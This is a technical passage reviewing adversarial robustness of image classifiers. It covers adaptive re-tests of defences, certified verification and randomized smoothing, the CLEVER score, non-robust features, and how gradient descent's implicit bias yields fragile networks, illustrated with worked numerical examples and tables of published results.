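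The designers reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. The approach also keeps clean accuracy high and needs only one pass through the network per prediction. They had good reasons to believe the robustness was real. Besides testing with AutoAttack, they started from a blank image and changed it without limit to increase the score for a chosen class. If the class was "cat", cat-like features appeared. This suggested that the gradients were useful, and researchers had previously seen such patterns in adversarially trained networks.

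Zhang and colleagues examined the argument and found that useful gradients over large distances did not guarantee useful gradients within 8/255. When they plotted the loss around an image, they saw many sharp spikes that would trap a gradient search. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many runs showed a clear overall slope with small spikes remaining. An attack that moves a long way can follow the overall slope, but one confined to a small budget may get stuck. The original attack also failed the test with planted errors, finding only 60% of them.

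They then trained the defence with the designers' published code and adapted the attack to it step by step. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 on 100 images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
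| The same, with a different loss and further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, which made the network much easier to attack. The drop could have reflected either masking or real robustness from CrossMax, so they gave the complete defence the images that had fooled the simplified version. It misclassified many of them too, which showed that CrossMax had made existing errors harder to find by gradient search.

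The first version of this re-test contained a serious mistake. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After ten stages, a perturbation could be ten times the allowed size. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results and added those of a separate re-test by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein. An attack curve is an upper estimate only if every perturbation stays within the budget, so a faulty attack can make a network look too weak as well as too strong. To prevent such mistakes, the corrected attack saves its final images, and a separate program checks them against the originals and the unmodified defence.

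The corrected figures still show some accuracy at a budget where ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have 0%. With 100 images, a result of 10.9% has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus six points, too small to affect the comparison with 61.8%. The re-test covered the networks that the published code produces, not the larger ones for which the designers reported their best results. Zhang and colleagues also consider the design useful for other purposes, such as generating images and showing what a network has learned.

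Some defences keep more than a small fraction of their claimed robustness under adaptive attack. Räber and colleagues placed learned image compression in front of an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 and attacked the combination in several ways, including with a smooth network trained to imitate the compression. Accuracy was higher when the compression model had learned to restore realistic detail. At a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy was 12.2% and 8.6% for two adjustable models set to low realism, about 21% for either model set to high realism, and 0.2% for plain JPEG. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstructions keep the image natural for the classifier and cover the attacker's changes with invented detail.

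They found no sign of masking, and accuracy under the high setting fell to 6% to 8% at 16/255, as it should when the budget grows. But most of their attacks used only ten steps, and for one of the two models they ran only standard PGD. The 21% is therefore an upper estimate, and a longer attack might lower it considerably.

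## Certificates: what can be proved about an ordinarily trained network

An attack curve gives an upper bound on robust accuracy at each budget. The certified curve gives a lower bound, because it counts only the test images proved robust at that budget. True robust accuracy lies between the two curves. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of these methods, describes attacks and proofs as approaching it from two sides.

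Suppose a network keeps 60% accuracy under an attack at some budget, and a verifier (a program that searches for proofs) certifies 35% of the images. The 25% of images between these two figures are undecided, because the attack found no perturbation that fools the network on them but the verifier couldn't prove that none exists. A stronger attack or verifier would shrink this gap even though the network stayed the same, so the gap measures what the tester doesn't know, and a wide gap is not evidence that the network is fragile.

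### Bounding a network with two neurons

Most verifiers handle networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with two inputs and two such neurons, which receive

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.3.

The network's score is s = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) − 0.1, and a positive score means "cat". For the image x = (0.6, 0.4), z₁ is 0.5, z₂ is 0.1, and the score is 0.3. The verifier must check whether the score stays positive when each input can change by up to 0.1.

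The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used it to train networks as well as to check them. It passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. For a layer with weights W and bias b, a range with centre μ and radius r becomes one with centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r. Here z₁ has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The range for z₂ has centre 0.1 and radius 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so it runs from −0.2 to 0.4, and the neuron's output runs from 0 to 0.4. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.2. Because this lower bound is negative, the method gives no certificate.

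No permitted input gives a score of −0.2. The first neuron's output is lowest when both inputs are low, and the second's is highest when both are high. Interval bounds treat the neurons as independent, so they combine these two extremes even though no single input produces both.

Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Since z₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.4, ReLU(z₂) never exceeds the straight line (2/3)(z₂ + 0.2), which meets it at both ends of the range. The first neuron is always positive, so its output is just z₁. Substituting both into the score gives

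s ≥ (x₁ − x₂)/3 + 0.133.

The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0.5, where it equals 0.133. That is positive, so the image is certified at a budget of 0.1.

An exact verifier splits the problem into cases. Where z₂ is negative, the second neuron outputs zero and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.6, which is at least 0.2 in the permitted range. Where z₂ is positive, the score is 0.7 − x₂, which is also at least 0.2. The lowest score is therefore exactly 0.2.

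Repeating these calculations at other budgets gives the largest budget at which each method succeeds. The last row shows the result for an attack that starts at the image and follows the gradient.

| Method | Result for the minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | at least 0.06 |
| Linear bounds | at least 0.167 |
| Exact verification | 0.2 |
| Gradient attack | at most 0.3 |

At the original image, only x₂ affects the score, so the attack raises x₂ and finds its first error at 0.3. Lowering both inputs by 0.2 reaches the nearest error, but the score rises slightly at the start of that path, so the gradient leads the attack away from that error.

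### Exact verification of larger networks

Case-splitting becomes expensive because every neuron whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call such neurons unstable. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output y, they introduce a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

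y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, these constraints force y to be 0, and if a = 1, they force y to equal z. Neurons that are always on or always off within the budget don't need the variable a. A general-purpose optimizer then searches for an input that satisfies all the constraints and gives a wrong label. Any input it finds is an adversarial example, and if it proves that none exists, the image is certified.

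Tjeng and colleagues used this method to determine the exact robust accuracy of several small classifiers of handwritten digits, which showed how many errors PGD had missed. For one architecture trained for certification, PGD found errors on 4.11% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 of the brightness range, and the true figure was 4.38%. For a version trained for a budget of 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of images at that budget, and the true figure was 48.98%. An attack curve can therefore be nearly ten points too high even when nobody has tried to mask the gradients. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured distances instead, and found that the distances from Carlini and Wagner's attack were often within 6.6% to 13% of the minimum on small networks.

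Li and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-complete, so every known method needs very long searches on the hardest cases. Unless P equals NP, no fast verifier is guaranteed to certify at least a fixed fraction of the true distance. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports that an early exact verifier could take several hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons.

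Current verifiers combine the two approaches in a procedure called branch and bound. They compute linear bounds for the whole permitted range, split it into cases only where those bounds are too weak, and repeat. α,β-CROWN, which runs this procedure on graphics processors, came first among 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition awarded 10 points for each correct answer and deducted 150 for each wrong one.

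The competition's rules also show a limit of these proofs. Many verifiers model exact arithmetic, but computers round results, so a network may behave differently from its mathematical description on inputs extremely close to a boundary. In 2026, the organizers re-ran every supposed counterexample on a fixed software version. If a counterexample's output violated the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, they didn't let it overturn another tool's proof.

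### What verifiers prove about ordinary networks

For ordinarily trained networks, verifiers usually prove almost nothing at the budgets researchers care about. Gowal and colleagues trained the same architectures in several ways and ran PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts. They then gave an exact solver up to ten minutes per image, with a linear method as a fallback. The table shows the accuracy of the best network of each kind on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. An exact solver was too slow for the ImageNet networks, so they used interval bounds alone.

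| Test, ℓ∞ budget | Training | Clean | Under PGD | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Ordinary | 99.4% | 72.3% | none |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 99.4% | 98.7% | none |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Interval bounds | 98.9% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | 83.3% | 12.8% | none |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 84.5% | 58.0% | none |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval bounds | 70.2% | 54.9% | 50.0% |
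| Small ImageNet, 1/255 | Ordinary | 51.2% | 0.0% | none |
| Small ImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 48.5% | 30.0% | none |
| Small ImageNet, 1/255 | Interval bounds | 16.0% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

The true robust accuracy of the ordinary digit classifier could be anything from 0% to 72.3%, while that of the classifier trained with interval bounds is between 97.8% and 97.9%. On small ImageNet, PGD fooled the ordinary network on every image, so its robust accuracy is exactly zero and no image can be certified.

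The CIFAR-10 rows show that provable robustness differs from actual robustness. The adversarially trained network was three points more accurate under attack than the one trained with interval bounds, and it may well be more robust. But none of its answers come with a proof, compared with half of the other network's.

Even when a verifier succeeds on a network not trained for verification, the distance it certifies can be far below the true one. On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues compared the distances certified by several fast methods with the exact distances. Under ℓ∞, the best certified distance was on average less than half the exact one. A certified curve from such a method would reach zero at about half the correct budget.

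Very small budgets are an exception. In the two-neuron network, both neurons are stable for any change below 0.033, so the score follows a single linear formula and the linear bound is exact. The bound is also exact for any other ReLU network if the budget is small enough, unless a neuron's input is exactly zero at the image. But a deep network has many thousands of neurons, and one of them is likely to switch on or off after a tiny change. So the certified curve for an ordinary network can start at clean accuracy and still collapse long before the attack curve does.

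### Why training for certification helps

Gowal and colleagues put the interval bounds into the training loss. For each training image, they calculate the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class. The loss is then

κ · L(actual scores) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case scores),

where κ falls from 1 to 1/2 during training and the budget grows gradually from zero. The bounds cost about as much as two extra passes through the network. No attack is involved, but this isn't ordinary training either, since the loss explicitly penalizes possible errors on perturbed inputs.

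The network learns weights for which the crude bounds are nearly exact. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, interval bounds alone left 68.4% of images without a certificate, and the exact solver reduced that only to 68.0%. At 2/255 the solver reduced it more, from 55.9% to 50.0%.

Training for certification also makes exact verification faster, because it leaves fewer neurons unstable. Tjeng and colleagues verified two networks with 4,804 neurons each. In the one trained for certification, an average of 121 neurons were unstable at a budget of 0.1, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. In the adversarially trained one, 546 were unstable and verification took 136 seconds per image. Verification timed out on some images, so the second network's error rate is known only to lie between 4.2% and 7.2%.

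Later methods lose less clean accuracy. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), recent training schemes combine adversarial attacks with such bounds, and developers then verify the trained network by branch and bound. Training still usually uses interval bounds because, although loose, they are easier to optimize than tighter ones.

### Randomized smoothing

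Randomized smoothing is another way to obtain certificates, and it doesn't require analysing the network's arithmetic. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise of strength σ is added to x.

To certify an image, the tester first classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common class, say "cat", as the candidate. The tester then classifies 100,000 fresh copies, counts the cats, and calculates a lower confidence bound p on the true share of cats, usually with 99.9% confidence. If p is above one half, g's answer is certified for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

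R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Otherwise the procedure abstains.

The same formula gives the distance to a flat boundary, but here f can have boundaries of any shape. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all the classifiers that label a share p of the original cloud "cat", the one whose share falls the most under this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. That classifier labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted cloud "cat", so f labels at least that share "cat" too. This share exceeds one half whenever ‖δ‖ is below R, so "cat" still wins the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from p alone.

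For example, let σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, the certified radius is 0.58. After any perturbation of length 0.3, the network still classifies at least 87% of the noisy copies as cats, and at length 0.5 at least 63%. To establish p = 0.99, the tester needs the network to classify about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies as cats. With p = 0.9, the radius would be only 0.32.

### Why smoothed curves drop to zero

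A certified curve from randomized smoothing falls gradually and then plunges to zero at a fixed radius. The plunge comes from the number of samples. Even if all n copies are cats, the tester can't conclude that p is 1, because a rare error might have been missed. With a permitted failure rate α, the best possible bound is p = α^(1/n), so no image can have a certified radius above

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

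At σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, this limit is 0.80 for 10,000 copies, 0.95 for 100,000 and 1.09 for a million. With 100,000 copies, the procedure would certify a radius of no more than 0.95 even for the classifier that labels every input "cat". The vertical drop at the right of the curve therefore marks the largest radius the procedure can certify, and the smoothed classifier may remain accurate well beyond it.

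A larger σ raises the limit on the radius but makes the images harder to recognize. With base networks trained on noisy images, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 using σ = 0.25, and 12% at a radius of 3 using σ = 1. Accuracy without any perturbation was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

### The certificate belongs to the vote

The theorem guarantees only g's answer, not f's. The network f might misclassify the clean image, or an image 0.01 away from it, while labelling 99% of the noisy copies correctly. The two classifiers f and g are the same only when f is linear, in which case the certified radius equals the true distance if p is known exactly. For deep networks, a developer who certifies g but deploys f to save computation has no guarantee.

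The deployed classifier also differs slightly from g, because it can use only a limited number of noisy copies. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make the vote almost even and so force many abstentions, although a wrong answer remains unlikely.

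The guarantee is also statistical. Each image has up to a 0.1% chance of receiving a radius that is too large, so a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates. Cohen and colleagues found that correcting for this hardly changes the curve.

### An ordinary classifier behind a denoiser

Smoothing works for any base classifier in theory, but most ordinary networks recognize too few noisy images for it to certify much. With σ = 0.25, the noise on a 224-by-224 image has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.5 that testers hope to certify. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) left the classifier unchanged and put a second network in front of it to remove the noise. They trained this denoiser partly to restore the original image and partly to preserve the label the classifier gave the clean image. When they had no access to the classifier's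 weights, they used similar networks in its place to train the denoiser.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a published diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by learning to remove noise, with BEiT, a large published image classifier, without training anything themselves. To match the noise added to the image, which has variance σ², to the noise the diffusion model expects, they chose the diffusion step t for which (1 − αₜ)/αₜ = σ², where αₜ is the share of the signal's variance that the model keeps at that step. They then multiplied the noisy image by √αₜ, denoised it in one pass and classified the result.

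The table compares certified ImageNet accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. "Clean" is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier on unperturbed images.

| Base classifier | Denoiser | Clean | Certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | None | 12% | 4% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | Trained with stand-ins | 56% | 31% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | Trained with the classifier | 60% | 33% |
| ResNet-50, trained on noise | None | 67% | 49% |
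| BEiT, no training on noise | Published diffusion model | 82.8% | 71.1% |

Part of the improvement in the last row comes from BEiT, which has 88.6% accuracy on its own. The diffusion model also removes noise better than a specialized denoiser. In a CIFAR-10 test at σ = 0.5, a classifier had 60.1% accuracy on images from a denoiser trained only at that noise level, and 72.3% on images from a diffusion model trained at all levels. Denoising in many small random steps made the images sharper but lowered classification accuracy, because the model added details that weren't in the original.

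Such certificates reveal little about the network inside, as results on CIFAR-10 show. Carlini and colleagues certified 70.6% accuracy at a radius of 0.25 with a WideResNet-28-10 trained ordinarily on CIFAR-10 alone. When Klabunde and colleagues attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 networks directly at that budget, accuracy was below 3%. The certified robustness comes from the noise, the denoiser and the vote, so it isn't incidental robustness of the classifier.

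Salman and colleagues applied the same idea to four commercial image services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose networks they could only query. To limit cost, they used 100 noisy copies of each image. With so few copies, they could certify a radius of at most 0.375 at 99.9% confidence, however robust the smoothed service was.

### Reading a published certified curve

Papers often report the best result at each radius, which can hide the fact that the user has to choose one noise level in advance. These are the ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues for each noise level.

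| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The headline curve combines the highest number in each column, but no single classifier achieves all of them. Certifying at a radius of 2 requires using a classifier with 60.0% clean accuracy. The zeros occur where the radius exceeds the largest that can be certified with 10,000 copies per image, which is 0.80, 1.60 and 3.20 for the three noise levels.

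The 71.1% isn't comparable to accuracy at the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, because a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each value by only about 0.33/255.

Recent work tries to improve the denoising step. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) aims to correct the mismatch between denoised pictures and the ones the classifier learned from. Carlini and colleagues had already seen the effect of this mismatch on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning the WideResNet on denoised images raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) studies stronger noise, with σ from 1 to 2, and uses the original image to guide the denoising over several steps. In its tests, taking a vote over repeated denoising runs improved certified accuracy on easy images, but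 the tests used only 250 ImageNet pictures, so differences of a few points between methods could be chance.

### CLEVER, an estimate that resembles a certificate

Some methods report a "lower bound" on the minimum distance without proving one. The best known is the CLEVER score, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It starts from the valid argument that if the correct class leads by Δ, and the lead can't shrink by more than L per unit of distance, then no perturbation shorter than Δ/L can change the label. But L is the steepest slope anywhere near the image, which is difficult to find.

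CLEVER estimates L by sampling. In the procedure described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the tester draws batches of random points around the image, calculates the slope at each point and keeps the steepest slope from each batch. The tester then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima and takes its upper end as L. According to the toolbox's documentation, no perturbation smaller than the resulting score can change the label, but this is true only if the estimate of L is high enough.

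In the two-neuron network, the lead is 0.3 and the steepest slope is 2, which occurs where the second neuron is off. Dividing the lead by this slope gives a valid bound of 0.15, below the true distance of 0.2. Where the second neuron is on, the slope is only 1. If every sampled point came from that region, the estimate would be 0.3, which is too large. With two inputs, random points would easily find both regions, but in thousands of dimensions a steep region can be too small for sampling to find.

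Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking flattens the slopes at most points, so CLEVER overestimates the distance on the same networks where gradient attacks fail. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the score uses the network's raw outputs, which don't saturate as probabilities do, and that when many points are sampled, some are likely to fall outside a small masked region. It also proposed a separate treatment for layers without a usable gradient.

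The reply addresses some common causes of masking, but "likely" is not a guarantee. The original tests had already produced false bounds. For two ImageNet networks, the CLEVER score was below the distance found by two attacks on more than 96% of images. The score was wrong on any image where an attack found an error closer than the score. It could also be too high on the other images, because the attacks may have missed the nearest error. A curve built from CLEVER scores may lie above the true curve, unlike a certified curve, or below it, unlike an attack curve, so it should not be grouped with either.

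## Why ordinary training should or should not produce robustness

Networks that fit the same training images equally well can differ greatly in how far their decision boundaries lie from those images. Theories of incidental robustness are attempts to explain which of these networks ordinary training produces. In some theories, this depends on the data, whose most predictive patterns may be easy to alter. In others, it depends on gradient descent, which may favour fragile networks even when robust ones would also fit the data.

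### Predictive patterns that are easy to alter

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that attacks exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. If the label y is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful when the correlation stays positive under the worst permitted perturbation:

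E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust.

Suppose a classifier has two independent, normally distributed measurements of each image. The coarse one averages +1 for cats and −1 for ships, with a standard deviation of 1. The fine one averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for ships, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Alone, the coarse measurement gives the right answer 84.1% of the time and the fine one 97.7%. The most accurate classifier gives the coarse measurement a weight of 1 and the fine one a weight of 40, and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change the measurements by up to 0.2 in ℓ2 distance can put almost all of that change into the fine one, which cuts accuracy to 9%. A classifier that used only the coarse measurement would still be right 78.8% of the time under an attack of the same size, but ordinary training does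 not favor that classifier, since it is less accurate on unaltered images.

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues attacked each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of cats marked "ship". The researchers trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

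| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random new classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, one fixed new class for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test. With random classes, the attack might add a faint trace of the new class's visible features, and Gabriel Goh found that this leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy. With a fixed rule, visible features lead a network to wrong answers. For example, if every cat in the training set is labeled "ship", a network that relies on ears and whiskers will call the test cats ships. The 43.7% accuracy therefore has to come from patterns in the perturbations.

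Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got lower accuracy, 46.8% with random classes and 21.9% with a fixed rule. Both are above the 10% expected by chance, but the size of the effect evidently depends on the details of the experiment. They also tested whether non-robust features are separate from the things people see, using test images that contained, as far as possible, only features that an adversarially trained network uses. Networks trained under the fixed rule scored 22% to 24% on the nine-class version of ImageNet, about twice the chance level, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10. They conclude that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible objects, such as a dog's nose. The ImageNet result supports this better than the CIFAR-10 result, which is close to chance.

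Ilyas and colleagues built a training set by starting from unrelated images and changing the pixels of each until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it did to a given training image. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a network with considerable robustness on real test images. When an ordinary network guided the changes instead, the resulting network had almost none. So training without attacks can yield a robust network if the data contain few fragile patterns. This robustness isn't quite incidental, however, because the altered images carried information about attacks.

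Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some adversarial examples, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability may have other causes too.

### The same experiment on medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images, including tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound. They used 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 to push each correctly classified training image toward a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. A new network trained on these images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% at detecting pneumonia, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was also well above chance on the other three collections.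 All accuracies are averaged over classes, so common diagnoses don't dominate.

Adversarial training, which discourages a network from using non-robust features, lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 88.55% to 76.08% for tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% for retinal scans. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the ordinary networks had at most 0.04% accuracy, while the adversarially trained ones had between 57% and 74%.

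The ordinary networks also performed poorly on images with blur, noise and other artificial corruptions. Their average accuracy was 24.89% for tissue slides and 27.72% for retinal scans, compared with 45.78% and 60.90% after adversarial training. On ImageNet-C, however, adversarial training had made networks perform worse, so a network that is more fragile under attack is not always more fragile under corruption.

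Mouton and colleagues used only random target classes, so leaked visible features may account for some of the accuracy. They also tested only one convolutional design, on 32-by-32-pixel images. Still, the experiment shows that useful non-robust features occur outside photographs of animals and vehicles too.

### What gradient descent prefers

Theorems about gradient descent usually concern gradient flow, an idealized version with infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, analysed it for networks whose output grows by a fixed power when all the weights grow together. Once such a network classifies every training point correctly with a low enough loss, its weights keep growing, and their direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

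minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point,

where θ contains all the weights and N(xᵢ) is the network's score for point xᵢ. In other words, training tends towards small weights that still give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

For a linear classifier, this preference helps robustness, because smaller weights at the same score mean a larger ℓ2 distance to the boundary. (When training includes attacks, gradient descent on a linear classifier instead tends towards the largest margin under attack, as *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) describes.) In a network with a hidden layer, small weights and large distances can conflict, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). The example below, adapted from theirs, has clustered data.

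### An example with sixteen clusters

In a simple hypothetical dataset, each image has 100 values and belongs to one of sixteen kinds, eight of cats and eight of ships. A typical image of kind j has the value 10 in position j and 0 everywhere else, and actual images differ from it only slightly. The sixteen typical images are at right angles to one another and 14.1 apart, so a robust classifier should be easy to find.

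An averaging network has one neuron for all cats and one for all ships:

s(x) = ReLU((x₁ + … + x₈)/10) − ReLU((x₉ + … + x₁₆)/10).

A cluster network has a separate neuron for each kind, with output ReLU(xⱼ/5 − 1). It adds the outputs of the cat neurons and subtracts those of the ship neurons. Both networks score every cat centre +1 and every ship centre −1.

An attacker starts with an image at the centre of the first cat cluster and moves it in the direction given by the sum of the ship centres minus the sum of the cat centres. This lowers each of the first eight values by an amount a and raises each of the next eight by a. In the averaging network, the cat neuron's output falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8a, while the ship neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.8a. The two are equal at a = 0.625, so any larger change makes the network classify the image as a ship. The perturbation has a length of 0.625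 × √16 = 2.5. A random perturbation of that length would typically change the score by less than 0.1.

The attack works because the averaging network adds up small changes in sixteen positions, fifteen of which are irrelevant to this kind of cat. In the cluster network, the other fifteen neurons output 0 until their inputs exceed 5, so the same attack lowers the score only from 1 to 0.875. To make the cluster network output "ship", the attacker has to lower x₁ to 5 and raise one of the ship values just past 5. That takes a perturbation of length 7.07, half the distance between two centres.

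Training is biased toward the averaging network because its weights are smaller. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a constant and dividing its outgoing weight by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. When the constant is chosen to minimize ½‖θ‖², each neuron contributes the norm of its incoming weights and bias times the absolute value of its outgoing weight. The total is 0.57 for the averaging network and 16.3 for the cluster network. Nearly all of the difference comes from the biases that keep neurons inactive near other clusters, and these biases also make the cluster network robust.

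This comparison doesn't prove that training avoids the cluster network, since gradient flow may end at a solution of the first-order conditions that doesn't have the smallest weights. Vardi and colleagues proved that every such solution is fragile. Their theorem covers two-layer networks of any width and m training points of length √d in d dimensions, with

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)),

where p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different points. (For the sixteen centres, p is 0 and the limit is 33 points.) If both classes make up a fixed share of the data, a perturbation no longer than a constant times √(d/m) changes the label of every training point. The same perturbation works for all of them, with its sign reversed for the other class. Yet a network that needs perturbations proportional to √d also exists.

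The theorem covers only training points, and only data sets with fewer points than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments on larger data sets, with up to d^1.5 random points in d dimensions, or about 31,600 points in 1,000 dimensions. After training, at least 92% of the points had scores close to the smallest in the set, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the labels of all of these points. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

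*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new test points and to training sets larger than the number of dimensions. The data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other. The paper proved that the same bias toward small weights makes the network both accurate on new test points and fragile. A perturbation of size proportional to √(d/k) changes the network's answer on almost every test point, although another network exists that withstands any perturbation up to √d/8. High accuracy on clean test points therefore does not show that training has found the robust solution.

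### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation function so that training on clustered data would favour something like the cluster network. Their neurons output

ReLU(w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. For an input of length 1, raising p multiplies the ordinary output by the cosine of the angle between w and x, to the power p − 1. A neuron that points at the average of eight cat centres has a cosine of 1/√8 with each of them, so with p = 3 its output shrinks to an eighth.

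With p = 3, separate neurons add less to ½‖θ‖² than one averaging neuron does. If the centres are rescaled to length 1 and there are no biases, one averaging neuron for the eight cat clusters adds 2.8 under the ordinary ReLU and 22.6 with p = 3, while eight separate neurons add 8 in both cases.

For K clusters with centres of length 1, Min and Vidal proved that an averaging classifier fails at perturbations of about 1/√K, while a classifier with separate neurons and p of at least 2 withstands perturbations of almost √2/2. In the sixteen-cluster example, these distances are 2.5 and 7.07. The proofs apply to explicit formulas. Min and Vidal conjecture that training reaches these formulas, and they support the conjecture with a partial theorem about early training and with experiments. When they trained networks on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions from very small starting weights, the results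 closely matched the formulas for both p = 1 and p = 3.

They also trained networks to distinguish odd from even handwritten digits. Higher values of p improved accuracy under adaptive PGD and slightly improved clean accuracy. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the explanation for artificial clusters does not fully account for the gain. Raising outputs to a power also flattens the response to weak inputs, which could mislead a gradient attack. On the ten-digit task, the advantage held under several types of attack, which makes such gradient masking a less likely explanation.

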